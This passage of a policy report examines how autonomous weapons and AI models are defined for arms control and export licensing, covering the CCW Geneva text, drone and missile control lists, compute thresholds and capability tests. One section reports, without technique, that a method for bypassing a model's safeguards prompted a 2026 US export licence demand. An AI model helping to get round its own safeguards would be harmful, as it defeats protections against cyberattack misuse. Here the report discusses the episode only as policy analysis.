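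The ICRC took the opposite view of the text's purpose. Its August working paper defended the paragraph in the July draft as "workable and principled" and as the foundation for everything after it, and so urged states not to narrow it. The adopted version is narrower mainly in its reference to loss of life, which matters fairly little because the test is what a system is capable of doing. The ICRC did not get its wording on specific targets, but the Chair's understanding gives it the result it wanted for a weapon that hunts tanks in general. Its proposed bans on certain targets did not depend on changing the definition.

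The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on further work. At a preparatory meeting a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria, which wanted negotiations on a protocol, said the outcome was well below its expectations and blamed late changes by a few delegations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

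In November 2026 the Review Conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding. The verb suits both states that want a treaty and states that prefer guidelines, since it can apply to either. The agreement also means that paragraph 25 will probably be a starting point for further bargaining, because sub-paragraph (c) leaves room to modify the description and exclude certain types of system.

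Norway expects that states will find it easier to narrow the text later than to broaden it, and their incentives support that expectation. If the instrument becomes binding, governments with air defences will have good reason to ask for an exclusion, and the consensus rule gives each of them a veto. An exclusion for guns that defend a ship against missiles would do little humanitarian harm, but it would be difficult to draft, because an exclusion for "defensive" systems would bring back the design-purpose test that the GGE declined to adopt.

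## Export controls on drones and missiles

Paragraph 25 of the Geneva text has no legal force in export licensing. Governments routinely license drone exports using lists of measurable features such as range, payload and flight time. Very few entries on these lists depend on whether a drone picks its own target.

### How a control list works

A control list names the goods, software and technology that require an export licence. A company checks its product against the list and, if it matches an entry, applies for a licence, stating the buyer and the intended use. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. The same drone may need a licence for export to one country but not to another.

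Most large exporting countries keep a munitions list for military equipment and a dual-use list for items with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the State Department runs the munitions list and the Commerce Department runs the dual-use list. Manufacturers generally prefer to deal with Commerce. Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) notes that backlogs can delay State Department licences and that some military sales also require notice to Congress.

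The Commerce Department's entry for non-military drones shows how exact a control list can be. As printed in the Federal Register (2026) in January, it covered drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and stay up for at least an hour. It also covered those with an endurance of 30 minutes to an hour if they were designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, gives its Mavic 3 camera drone a flight time of 46 minutes but rates it only for winds up to about 43 km/h. Both armies in Ukraine use the Mavic to find targets, but the entry would apparently not have covered an identical drone sold by an American company, because its wind rating would be about 3 km/h too low.

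The same entry defines an operator as a person who "initiates or commands" the flight. Someone who starts the flight and does nothing more is therefore an operator, so the entry treats a drone that flies itself the same as one that a pilot steers throughout.

On 14 August 2026 the US Commerce Department dropped the gust test from its drone export controls and raised the endurance threshold from 30 minutes to three hours, according to Defence Network. The outlet explains that hobbyists can now get technology that only specialist manufacturers used to have. Two months later China announced new drone controls, also with a three-hour threshold (Chen 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). The three-hour threshold probably won't last much longer than the 30-minute one, because batteries and engines keep improving.

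Catch-all rules cover items that fall below every threshold. *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the missile regime's version, under which an exporter needs permission for an unlisted item once the government has warned that the buyer may use it to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. American and European rules add catch-alls for some military uses in particular countries. A catch-all resembles the general purpose criterion in the chemical and biological weapons conventions and has the same weakness, because it depends on somebody knowing what the buyer intends.

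### The missile regime and its nuclear line

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the main international arrangement on long-range drones. Seven governments announced it in 1987, and 35 now take part. Members agree to apply a common list of controlled items through their own laws, but the regime is not a treaty, and no member can force another to refuse a sale.

Category I covers the most sensitive items on the list. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) includes in it any complete drone that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members accept a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I systems, whatever their intended use, and do not export the factories that make them.

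The negotiators of the Missile Technology Control Regime chose its payload and range thresholds with nuclear weapons in mind. Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who helped negotiate the regime, described the origin of both numbers in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), in a passage that CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* reproduces. In 1983, a specialist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The 300 km range was based on Korea, the most compact place where anyone expected such missiles to spread. The officials also considered an accuracy limit, because even a nuclear missile would do much less damage to a city if it missed by more than about 10 km. The drone entry has no accuracy limit.

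Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, adds that governments found 300 km a convenient figure to agree on. In 1993 the members extended the regime's purpose to cover missiles for chemical and biological weapons, which can be far lighter than 500 kg. They kept the 300 km and 500 kg thresholds but added a strong presumption against exporting any missile, listed or not, if they judged that the buyer intended to use it for weapons of mass destruction.

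Less sensitive items are in Category II, and members decide whether to export them case by case. This category includes drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever they carry. It also includes shorter-range drones with an aerosol tank of more than 20 litres, because a crop sprayer could spread a chemical or biological agent. These drones are covered if they have "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability" or if a person can fly them beyond direct sight. Since either capability is enough, autonomy makes no practical difference to whether most sprayers are covered.

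Under the annex, officials measure a drone's range as the greatest one-way distance it can fly on a full tank, at its most efficient speed and in still air, regardless of the reach of its radio link. They also have to consider whether the owner could extend that range by carrying less payload and more fuel. A seller therefore can't get a drone off the list by fitting a weak radio. This approach is a useful model for rules about software limits.

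### How the United States moved large drones out of the presumption

The drone entry in the 1987 annex covered cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. Reusable armed drones hardly existed then. The Reaper and the large Global Hawk surveillance drone later crossed both thresholds, so the United States had to presume against selling them, even to friendly governments.

Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, argued in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that such aircraft "technically meet this definition" but don't pose the nuclear threat it was meant to address. He had a point, since a country would be unlikely to choose a slow propeller drone to deliver its first atomic bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ford's former colleague Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier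 to relax them later for conventionally armed missiles.

The United States spent three years proposing changes to the other MTCR members, who decide by consensus. On 24 July 2020, without their agreement, it announced its own interpretation, under which it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as the kinds of drone affected. The speed limit excludes most cruise missiles, which fly faster, but the original definition does not include speed.

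Wilson and Swope (2025) explain in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports of both missiles and drones case by case. CSIS notes that the presumption of denial remained. On 15 September 2025 the Trump administration loosened the policy further, but only for drones. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes the State Department as saying it would review drone exports "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft". Reuters (2025) reported that this would allow the sale of more than 100 Reaper-type drones to Saudi Arabia.

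The comparison with fighters is reasonable up to a point. The regime has always excluded crewed aircraft, even though an F-16 can carry a nuclear bomb much further than 300 km. But the annex puts cruise missiles and reconnaissance drones in one entry, so its members never had to distinguish between them. The new American policy depends on that distinction, and a drone that flies 1,000 km and crashes into its target fits both descriptions. The United States included a definition of "cruise missile" in its 2018 proposal to the other members, but they did not adopt it.

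Tom Karako, who wrote the CSIS paper, thinks the changes are far too small. He would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, because American restraint has helped Turkey, Israel, South Korea and China build up their own drone industries. He points out that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in 2022. The Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so Turkey, a member of the regime, could export it under Category II. That supports his claim that the rule redirected trade, but it also suggests that 500 kg was a poor measure of military value, since the TB2 destroyed many armoured vehicles with less than a third of that payload.

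American export policy at the end of 2026 combines old limits with new exceptions. JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy’* reports that a February order on arms transfers directed agencies to use exports as a tool of strategy but did not amend the export statutes or regulations. The Commerce Department's January rule lets companies send some long-range civilian drones to close partners without an individual licence, provided the drone cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km. That old nuclear threshold therefore still decides some cases, although the State Department no longer uses it to decide sales of the Reaper drone.

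### Four drones measured against the lists

The table applies these thresholds to a large armed drone (the Reaper), a long-range one-way attack drone (the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities), a loitering munition (the Harpy) and a small quadcopter. The Reaper figures come from the US Air Force. Those for the Shahed-136 and the quadcopter are common estimates, and published figures for the Harpy vary by version. The armed versions belong on munitions lists, so the endurance column shows how an unarmed civilian drone with the same performance would be treated.

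| Drone | Payload | Reach | Missile regime | Three-hour endurance line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | About 1,700 kg | About 1,850 km | Category I | Above |
| Shahed-136 | About 50 kg | Up to about 2,000 km | Category II | Above |
| Harpy | Roughly 15 to 30 kg | About 200 km advertised, with up to nine hours in the air | Category II | Above |
| Attack quadcopter | 1 to 3 kg | 10 to 20 km | Not covered | Below |

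The Harpy falls in Category II of the missile regime, even though its stated range of 200 km is below the 300 km threshold. The regime counts how far a drone could fly in one direction, whether or not anyone would send it that far. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, so even at 100 km/h it could fly 900 km.

The regime does not cover the quadcopter at all. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that the MTCR does not control drones below its range and payload thresholds. A thousand quadcopters might together carry two tonnes of explosive, but none could carry its load 300 km.

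The figures in the table would stay the same if software, rather than a person, chose the target. A Reaper whose software selected vehicles would still carry 1,700 kg, and a Shahed that flew to fixed coordinates would have the same range as one that searched for air-defence radars. The $70 vision module that helps a Ukrainian quadcopter hit its target adds nothing to its payload or flight time. These parameters were a decent proxy for danger when the concern was nuclear warheads, but they are a very poor proxy for autonomy, which costs little and adds almost no weight.

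### Entries that do mention autonomy, swarming or recognition

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 participating states, is the main export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Like the missile regime, it is voluntary, and governments turn its lists into law themselves. The European Union's dual-use list, for example, implements the controls of both regimes (EU Monitor, *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation*, 2021).

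Wassenaar's munitions list has an entry for drones "specially designed or modified for military use". It covers both remotely piloted vehicles and "autonomous programmable vehicles", so autonomy has no separate consequence. Another entry covers military equipment for recognising or identifying targets. A little-known third entry covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment. A program that turns a camera drone into a weapon that hunts tanks would seem to fit this entry quite well. The entry may be the closest thing in the Wassenaar lists to a control on the software in the cheap quadcopter, although whether it applies still depends on what the maker designed the program to do.

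The US Munitions List goes further, with an entry in its aircraft category for "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems". The State Department clarified in *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* that the term means a system that changes an aircraft's path to avoid hostile threats without input from a pilot or operator. The entry covers autonomy in protecting the aircraft, but not in choosing what to attack.

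A second entry covers flight control systems with "swarming capability", which it defines as drones interacting to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, to "coordinate targeting". The hypothetical swarm of 1,000 fits this definition almost exactly. The entry also applies to a single drone in a crate, because it depends on the control system rather than the number of drones launched. Its drawback is that it also covers search-and-rescue drones that interact to keep formation, since the first half of the definition does not require a weapon.

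In other parts of the American list, the State Department deliberately ignores autonomy. In a revision published in the Federal Register (2025), it explained that the type of control is "irrelevant" to whether a ground vehicle is listed, so a robot tank is treated as a tank. For underwater drones, the department relied partly on size. K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption* (2025) notes that the rule also covers large vehicles used in oceanography and the oil industry. The department had to create a licence exemption for some of this work.

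The UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their arms transfers, originally described combat aircraft without specifying whether they were crewed. Since a 2016 review, it has explicitly included uncrewed combat aircraft. Its missile category covers weapons with a range of at least 25 km and includes "remotely piloted vehicles" with the characteristics of missiles. The Reaper fits the aircraft category, and the Shahed fits the missile category. The Harpy roughly fits the missile category too, although nobody pilots it remotely. The quadcopter's range is too short for the missile category, and it does not fit easily under aircraft that fire weapons because it is itself the munition.

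The Arms Trade Treaty uses these descriptions. Its parties may not define the main categories more narrowly than the Register did when the treaty entered into force in December 2014, but they don't have to follow later changes to the Register. Neither instrument has an entry for autonomy, swarming or target recognition, and autonomy has little effect on whether a weapon is covered. The Phalanx, for example, attacks by itself, but its 20 mm gun is below the 75 mm minimum for the artillery category in both instruments. That category therefore doesn't cover the gun on its own, though a warship carrying one is covered as a warship.

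The decision-support system, another of the example systems, is built for military command and would need an export licence under the software entries in Wassenaar's munitions list, but the Register does not cover it. The drone entries cannot cover the cyberattack agent or the general-purpose model, because neither has a range, payload or endurance.

### "Specially designed" and civilian parts

Drones consist largely of parts also used in phones, cars and toys. Control lists mostly deal with this by covering a part only if it was "specially designed" for a listed item. The phrase appears throughout export law, but its meaning varies by list.

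The missile annex uses "specially designed" narrowly, so a part is specially designed for a missile only if it "has no other function or use". The phrase "designed or modified" is looser and covers parts made to suit one application that can still serve others. The loosest phrase, "capable of", covers anything suitable for a purpose, even if nobody configured it for that purpose. The annex's example is a military-grade memory circuit, which is "capable of" working in a guidance system whatever its maker intended.

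That last definition is relevant to the Geneva text, which also uses "capable of". The Chair of the talks left open whether a drone counts if it would need different software to choose its own targets. An export official who used the missile regime's definition would probably count such a drone, and would then have to control many ordinary drones with good cameras.

The Wassenaar Arrangement does not define "specially designed." American regulations use a long test that first covers parts made for use in or with a listed item, then excludes several groups, including screws, parts equivalent to those in unlisted products already in production, and parts developed from the start for both listed and unlisted products. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, exporters should first check whether the item is on the munitions list for some other reason, in which case they can skip the test. The exclusions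 keep the list manageable, but they also mean that a drone maker who uses only civilian parts may use no controlled parts.

CNN reported in 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence had taken 52 components out of one of Russia's Shahed drones and traced 40 of them to 13 American companies. Most of the chips in these drones are ordinary commercial products. Western governments responded with a shared list of about 50 customs codes for goods that Russia's weapons makers need. The list covers whole classes of electronics, which avoids arguments about what each item was designed for. Such a broad rule is tolerable against one sanctioned country but would be unworkable for world trade as a whole.

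Software is even harder to control. The missile annex exempts software in the public domain and general-purpose programs sold to anyone. ArduPilot, a free autopilot that hobbyists developed, reportedly flew the drones that Ukraine used against Russian bomber bases in June 2025. The annex does limit updates to listed items. A company with a licence for such an item may send bug fixes without applying again, provided they do not otherwise enhance what the item can do. This permission would not cover an update that enabled a licensed drone to find its own targets. But the rule helps only if the drone is on the list, and the quadcopter is not.

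### National lists after Wassenaar stalled

Changes to the Wassenaar lists require consensus among the participants, including Russia. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have accused it of blocking new controls. The lists have still changed in small ways, but several important proposals have not been adopted.

Governments that wanted those controls adopted them at home. Spain, the Netherlands, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and the United States all added items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment between 2023 and 2024. The American rule of September 2024 dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy it. In 2025 the European Union added items to its common list that Wassenaar had failed to adopt. Acting outside Wassenaar is faster than waiting for consensus,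 and Russia cannot veto it. But the measures mostly covered computing and manufacturing, and none of these governments seems to have added a general entry for weapons that choose their own targets.

China's export control list probably matters most for small drones, because Chinese companies make most of them. China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the missile regime, although it has promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines. Its rules of October 2026, in force since 18 November, cover complete aircraft, components, software and technology above set thresholds, according to DIGITIMES's *China tightens drone export controls, extending restrictions to critical components, technologies* (2026). Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) mentions autopilots "specially designed for unmanned aircraft". An autopilot keeps a drone in the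 air and on course, but the software that recognises a tank can be a separate program on a separate chip, so a licence requirement for autopilots does not necessarily cover the recognition software.

Governments can also use national control lists in disputes that have little to do with weapons. In August 2026 China ordered a strict case-by-case review of listed drones and parts bound for the United States, citing national security and non-proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026). A week later the White House announced tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones. Buyers who lose a supplier for such reasons will look for another, and for small drones they can usually find one.

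## Export controls on AI models, software and computing power

Licence rules for airframes and autopilots may not cover the program that recognises a tank. To control that program, a government has to list the software, the AI model inside it or the chips used to train the model. Governments have listed software before, and they later had to loosen the two best-known controls, on encryption and hacking tools.

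### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War it was almost entirely a military technology, and the United States kept it on the munitions list. Exporters needed individual licences that named the customer, and approval could take months. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how officials tried to separate military products from civilian ones by the strength of their encryption, much as they might classify guns by calibre.

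US officials measured the strength of encryption by the length of the key in bits, because each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve certain products for export if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. In 1998 the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit keys, which are about 65,000 times harder to break, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. Key length was easy to measure, but it did not separate military from civilian uses, because a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general sending a top-secret message.

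Programmers resisted the controls too. Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program, PGP, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's human-readable source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan, and the government did not challenge it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish encryption code online and won in two courts. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but new regulations made the case moot before the rehearing. American courts therefore never settled whether the government could require a licence to publish such code.

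Under those regulations, issued in January 2000, companies could export most products that were widely sold after a single review, whatever the key length. Tighter rules remained for sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protects large communications networks. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which made encryption essential to commerce, and to free software that programmers around the world could copy and improve. Export controls had worked for about forty years, while few companies made encryption and few civilians wanted it. AI models already have many makers and a great many civilian users, so they resemble the encryption of the 1990s more than that of the 1950s.

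### Intrusion software

In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade or defeat a computer's protections to take data or change how the machine runs. The new controls covered the products that deliver and command such programs, and the know-how for developing them.

When officials proposed the American version in 2015, they received almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters argued that the entries covered more than the drafters intended, burdened legitimate business and could cripple security research. On the last objection, the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* explains that researchers show a flaw is real by building a working demonstration, using the same tools as an attacker.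 An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain it to the company.

More than a hundred members of Congress objected, and the US government took the issue back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 the participating states narrowed the wording to focus on tools for "command and control". They also exempted know-how that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and products that only provide basic software updates.

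Under a test added by the 2021 US rule, exporters can send these tools to most countries without a licence unless they have reason to know that someone will use them on a computer system without its owner's permission. Permission is easier to document than purpose, because a company that hires people to attack its own network signs a contract with them. The rule controls the tools and know-how related to intrusion software, but not the software itself, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*.

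The definition seems workable now, but the American rule came eight years after the first Wassenaar text, and AI developers release new models every few months.

### Entry 4E091

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added AI model weights to the US dual-use list as entry 4E091, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau reasoned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and improve military planning. It controlled the weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once, and because the other parts of a model are often public or easy to reconstruct.

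The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers use, might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 30,000 of them would take roughly three months to reach the threshold. Exporting the weights of such a model required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

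The Bureau exempted weights that a developer had openly published. It also put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, where the weights stay on the developer's servers. The exemption for published weights makes sense given the limits of what a licence can achieve, because nobody can recall a model after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. But it is odd as a measure of danger, since a model on guarded servers needed a licence while an equally capable one that anybody could download did not.

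Companies never had to comply with the entry. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The formal repeal followed in November 2026.

### How far a compute threshold slips

Training compute has advantages as a proxy for danger because engineers can measure it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and the largest training runs need buildings full of specialised chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as a practical, though indirect, measure of risk.

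The main defect is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of about three each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows the effect on a model that needed exactly 10²⁶ operations in January 2025, with a factor of ten added as an illustration.

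| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over two years | Operations needed in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10²² |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match the original model after two years while using about a ninth of the threshold. The government could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but a lower threshold would cover more and more ordinary companies and universities. *The Closing Window* warns that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors.

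Supporters of international limits also disagree about where those limits should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above specified thresholds, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At a threefold gain each year, that thousandfold gap equals more than six years of progress.

Developers can also add abilities after the main training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Entry 4E091 counted these operations, but they would rarely have pushed a model over the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would still be at about half the threshold after another 1 percent, even if fine-tuning had taught it to plan air strikes.

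A developer can train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation, to produce similar abilities with much less compute. A model may also perform better, without further training, if its user lets it work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty based on the compute used when a model runs.

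The threshold is least useful for the small models that guide weapons. A program that recognises vehicles might need 10 billion operations to process one image, and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 images, each shown 500 times, would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 10²⁶ threshold is more than 60 million times higher. A single H100 could in principle do this training in about an hour, so a control on large clusters of chips would not stop it either. No plausible compute threshold could cover the software in a cheap attack quadcopter without also covering programs that count cars or sort parcels.

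### Testing what a model can do

A licence requirement could instead depend on how a model performs in a test, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in widely used software. A test measures the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, and it would cover an efficient model that falls below the threshold.

But if testers fail to draw out a dangerous capability, a later user with better instructions or tools may still succeed. Tests for known dangers also miss unknown ones, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use them to adjust a compute threshold rather than to replace it. *Beyond Training* similarly treats compute as a first screen. For large models, it seems sensible to combine the two: training compute would determine which developers have to submit a model for testing, and the result would determine whether the model needs a licence. Small targeting models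 would fall below the compute threshold, so they would need their own control-list entry.

The United States tried something like a capability control in June 2026, without an agreed test. Anthropic had released two powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

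The dispute was about a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards. A company, reportedly Amazon, had told the government about it. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

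American and British officials both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. Such a review is not enough if someone later finds a way round the safeguards. Testing can continue after release if the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it, but it has to happen before release if the weights are published.

Deciding who should run the tests is just as difficult. Developers know their models best but lose money if the models fail. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, and the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argues that even if the government was right about the danger, the main failure was the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging the claim. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with clear standards. Days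 before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after a third-party assessment.

A standard process would also have to specify whether testers leave the safeguards on. Tests with safeguards measure the product that customers receive, while tests without them measure what someone could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. The 2026 Geneva text leaves a similar question open for drones whose software can change.

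### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter also raised the question of whether export law covers remote use. Fable's users receive answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on any access to the model. Controls on the weights fit export law best but would not affect ordinary users.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether access to a model is an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but officials have traditionally taken "release" to mean revealing the technology itself, such as source code. The rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could argue that foreign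 companies use a model's answers to distil copies of it. The exclusion of object code weakens that argument, because distillation is also a laborious way to extract something the user never sees.

Earlier practice also weakens the government's case. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to justify a licence requirement for foreigners from any country.

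On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos and later withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal did not settle whether the government could impose the controls again.

### The controls in force in December 2026

With entry 4E091 gone and the June letter withdrawn, American controls apply mainly to chips. The main threshold, as quoted in the 2025 framework, is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, a figure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The H100 scores about 15,800. Less powerful chips can also be controlled if their performance is high enough for their area.

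The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends these controls to some cloud computing. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies.

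The licence applies to the chips, so the Bureau does not have to argue that renting them remotely is an export. But the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and the same chips can run those systems or train a military model. An official would have to find out what the customer is doing with the chips.

The European Union's dual-use list includes Wassenaar's entries on intrusion software and some advanced computing chips, but apparently has no entry for model weights. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of models above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the threshold does not restrict exports. China restricts exports of some AI techniques by function, including software that recommends content to individual users. It does not seem to have a general licence requirement for exporting model weights, and Chinese companies publish many of the leading open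 models.

Those open models are now a target of American policy. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that officials have discussed restricting Chinese models, alleging that their developers distilled them from American ones. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the Treasury Secretary has called sanctions an option and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at particular chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint.

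### The seven systems under these definitions

| System | Weights above 10²⁶ operations (repealed) | Intrusion-software tools | Test for finding and exploiting software flaws | Test for recognising military targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | No | No | No | Yes, missiles and aircraft |
| Harpy | No | No | No | Yes, radars |
| Cheap quadcopter | No | No | No | Partly, since it follows what the pilot picks |
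| Swarm of 1,000 | Almost certainly not | No | No | Yes |
| Decision-support system | Only if it uses a very large model | No | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack agent | Only if it uses a very large model | Probably, if its maker built it for attacks | Yes | No |
| General-purpose model | Yes, if large enough and unpublished | Probably not | Some can | Possibly |

The intrusion-software entry covers only tools "specially designed or modified" for the purpose, so it could apply to the cyberattack agent but not to the general-purpose model, even if both have the same abilities. A test based on whether a system can recognise military targets would cover most of the weapons that the compute threshold misses. But a program for counting lorries could meet that test after brief retraining on pictures of tanks, so officials would have to test each new version.

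### Weapon, dual-use item or neither

General-purpose models can now do work that only skilled attackers used to do. Mayer Brown describes the abilities behind the June letter as finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working exploits for them. Developers have also restricted access to such models. When Mythos 5 returned in late June, it went first to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another developer released new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request.

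The argument for treating such a model as a weapon is that it can give any number of users at once most of the skill an attack requires. American law does not require a munition to be explosive, and it listed encryption as a munition for many years. Munitions licensing would also require developers to identify each foreign customer, and some already do something close to this for their most capable models.

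One argument against export controls is that the same ability that helps an attacker find a flaw in a program also lets the program's owner find and repair it first, which is why defenders of power grids and hospitals want access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that shutting the models down did not improve safety. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that all software has flaws that need repair, and that this is not in itself a national security crisis. That argument applies to the minor flaws that Anthropic described, but it is inadequate if a model can find serious flaws faster than people can repair them.

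A model that answers questions on a company's server is not a weapon under international humanitarian law, because it is not an instrument for carrying out attacks. An agent that a military builds on that model to break into enemy networks could be a weapon. Restricted access does not show that the model is a weapon. Access to morphine is also restricted, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were defenders.

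"Dual-use item" is therefore the best description, even though the American list no longer has an entry for such a model. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary category on that list once it has identified the technical features that concern it. The category also affects which arguments count. Diffie and Landau explain that officials who license dual-use goods consider whether buyers can get the same thing elsewhere, while munitions law makes no such allowance. Anthropic's point that other public models could find the same flaws would matter in a dual-use decision but count for very little in a munitions one. That point will become harder to dismiss as open models, which anyone can download, catch up with closed ones.

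## Whether compliance with a definition can be checked

Two quadcopters can have the same motors, camera and warhead even if only one needs a pilot to pick its target. The 2026 Geneva text distinguishes between them because it classifies systems by what they are capable of doing, but an inspector could not tell them apart by physically examining them. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous might require only flipping a switch in its software. A government that suspects its rivals of doing this has little reason to comply itself.

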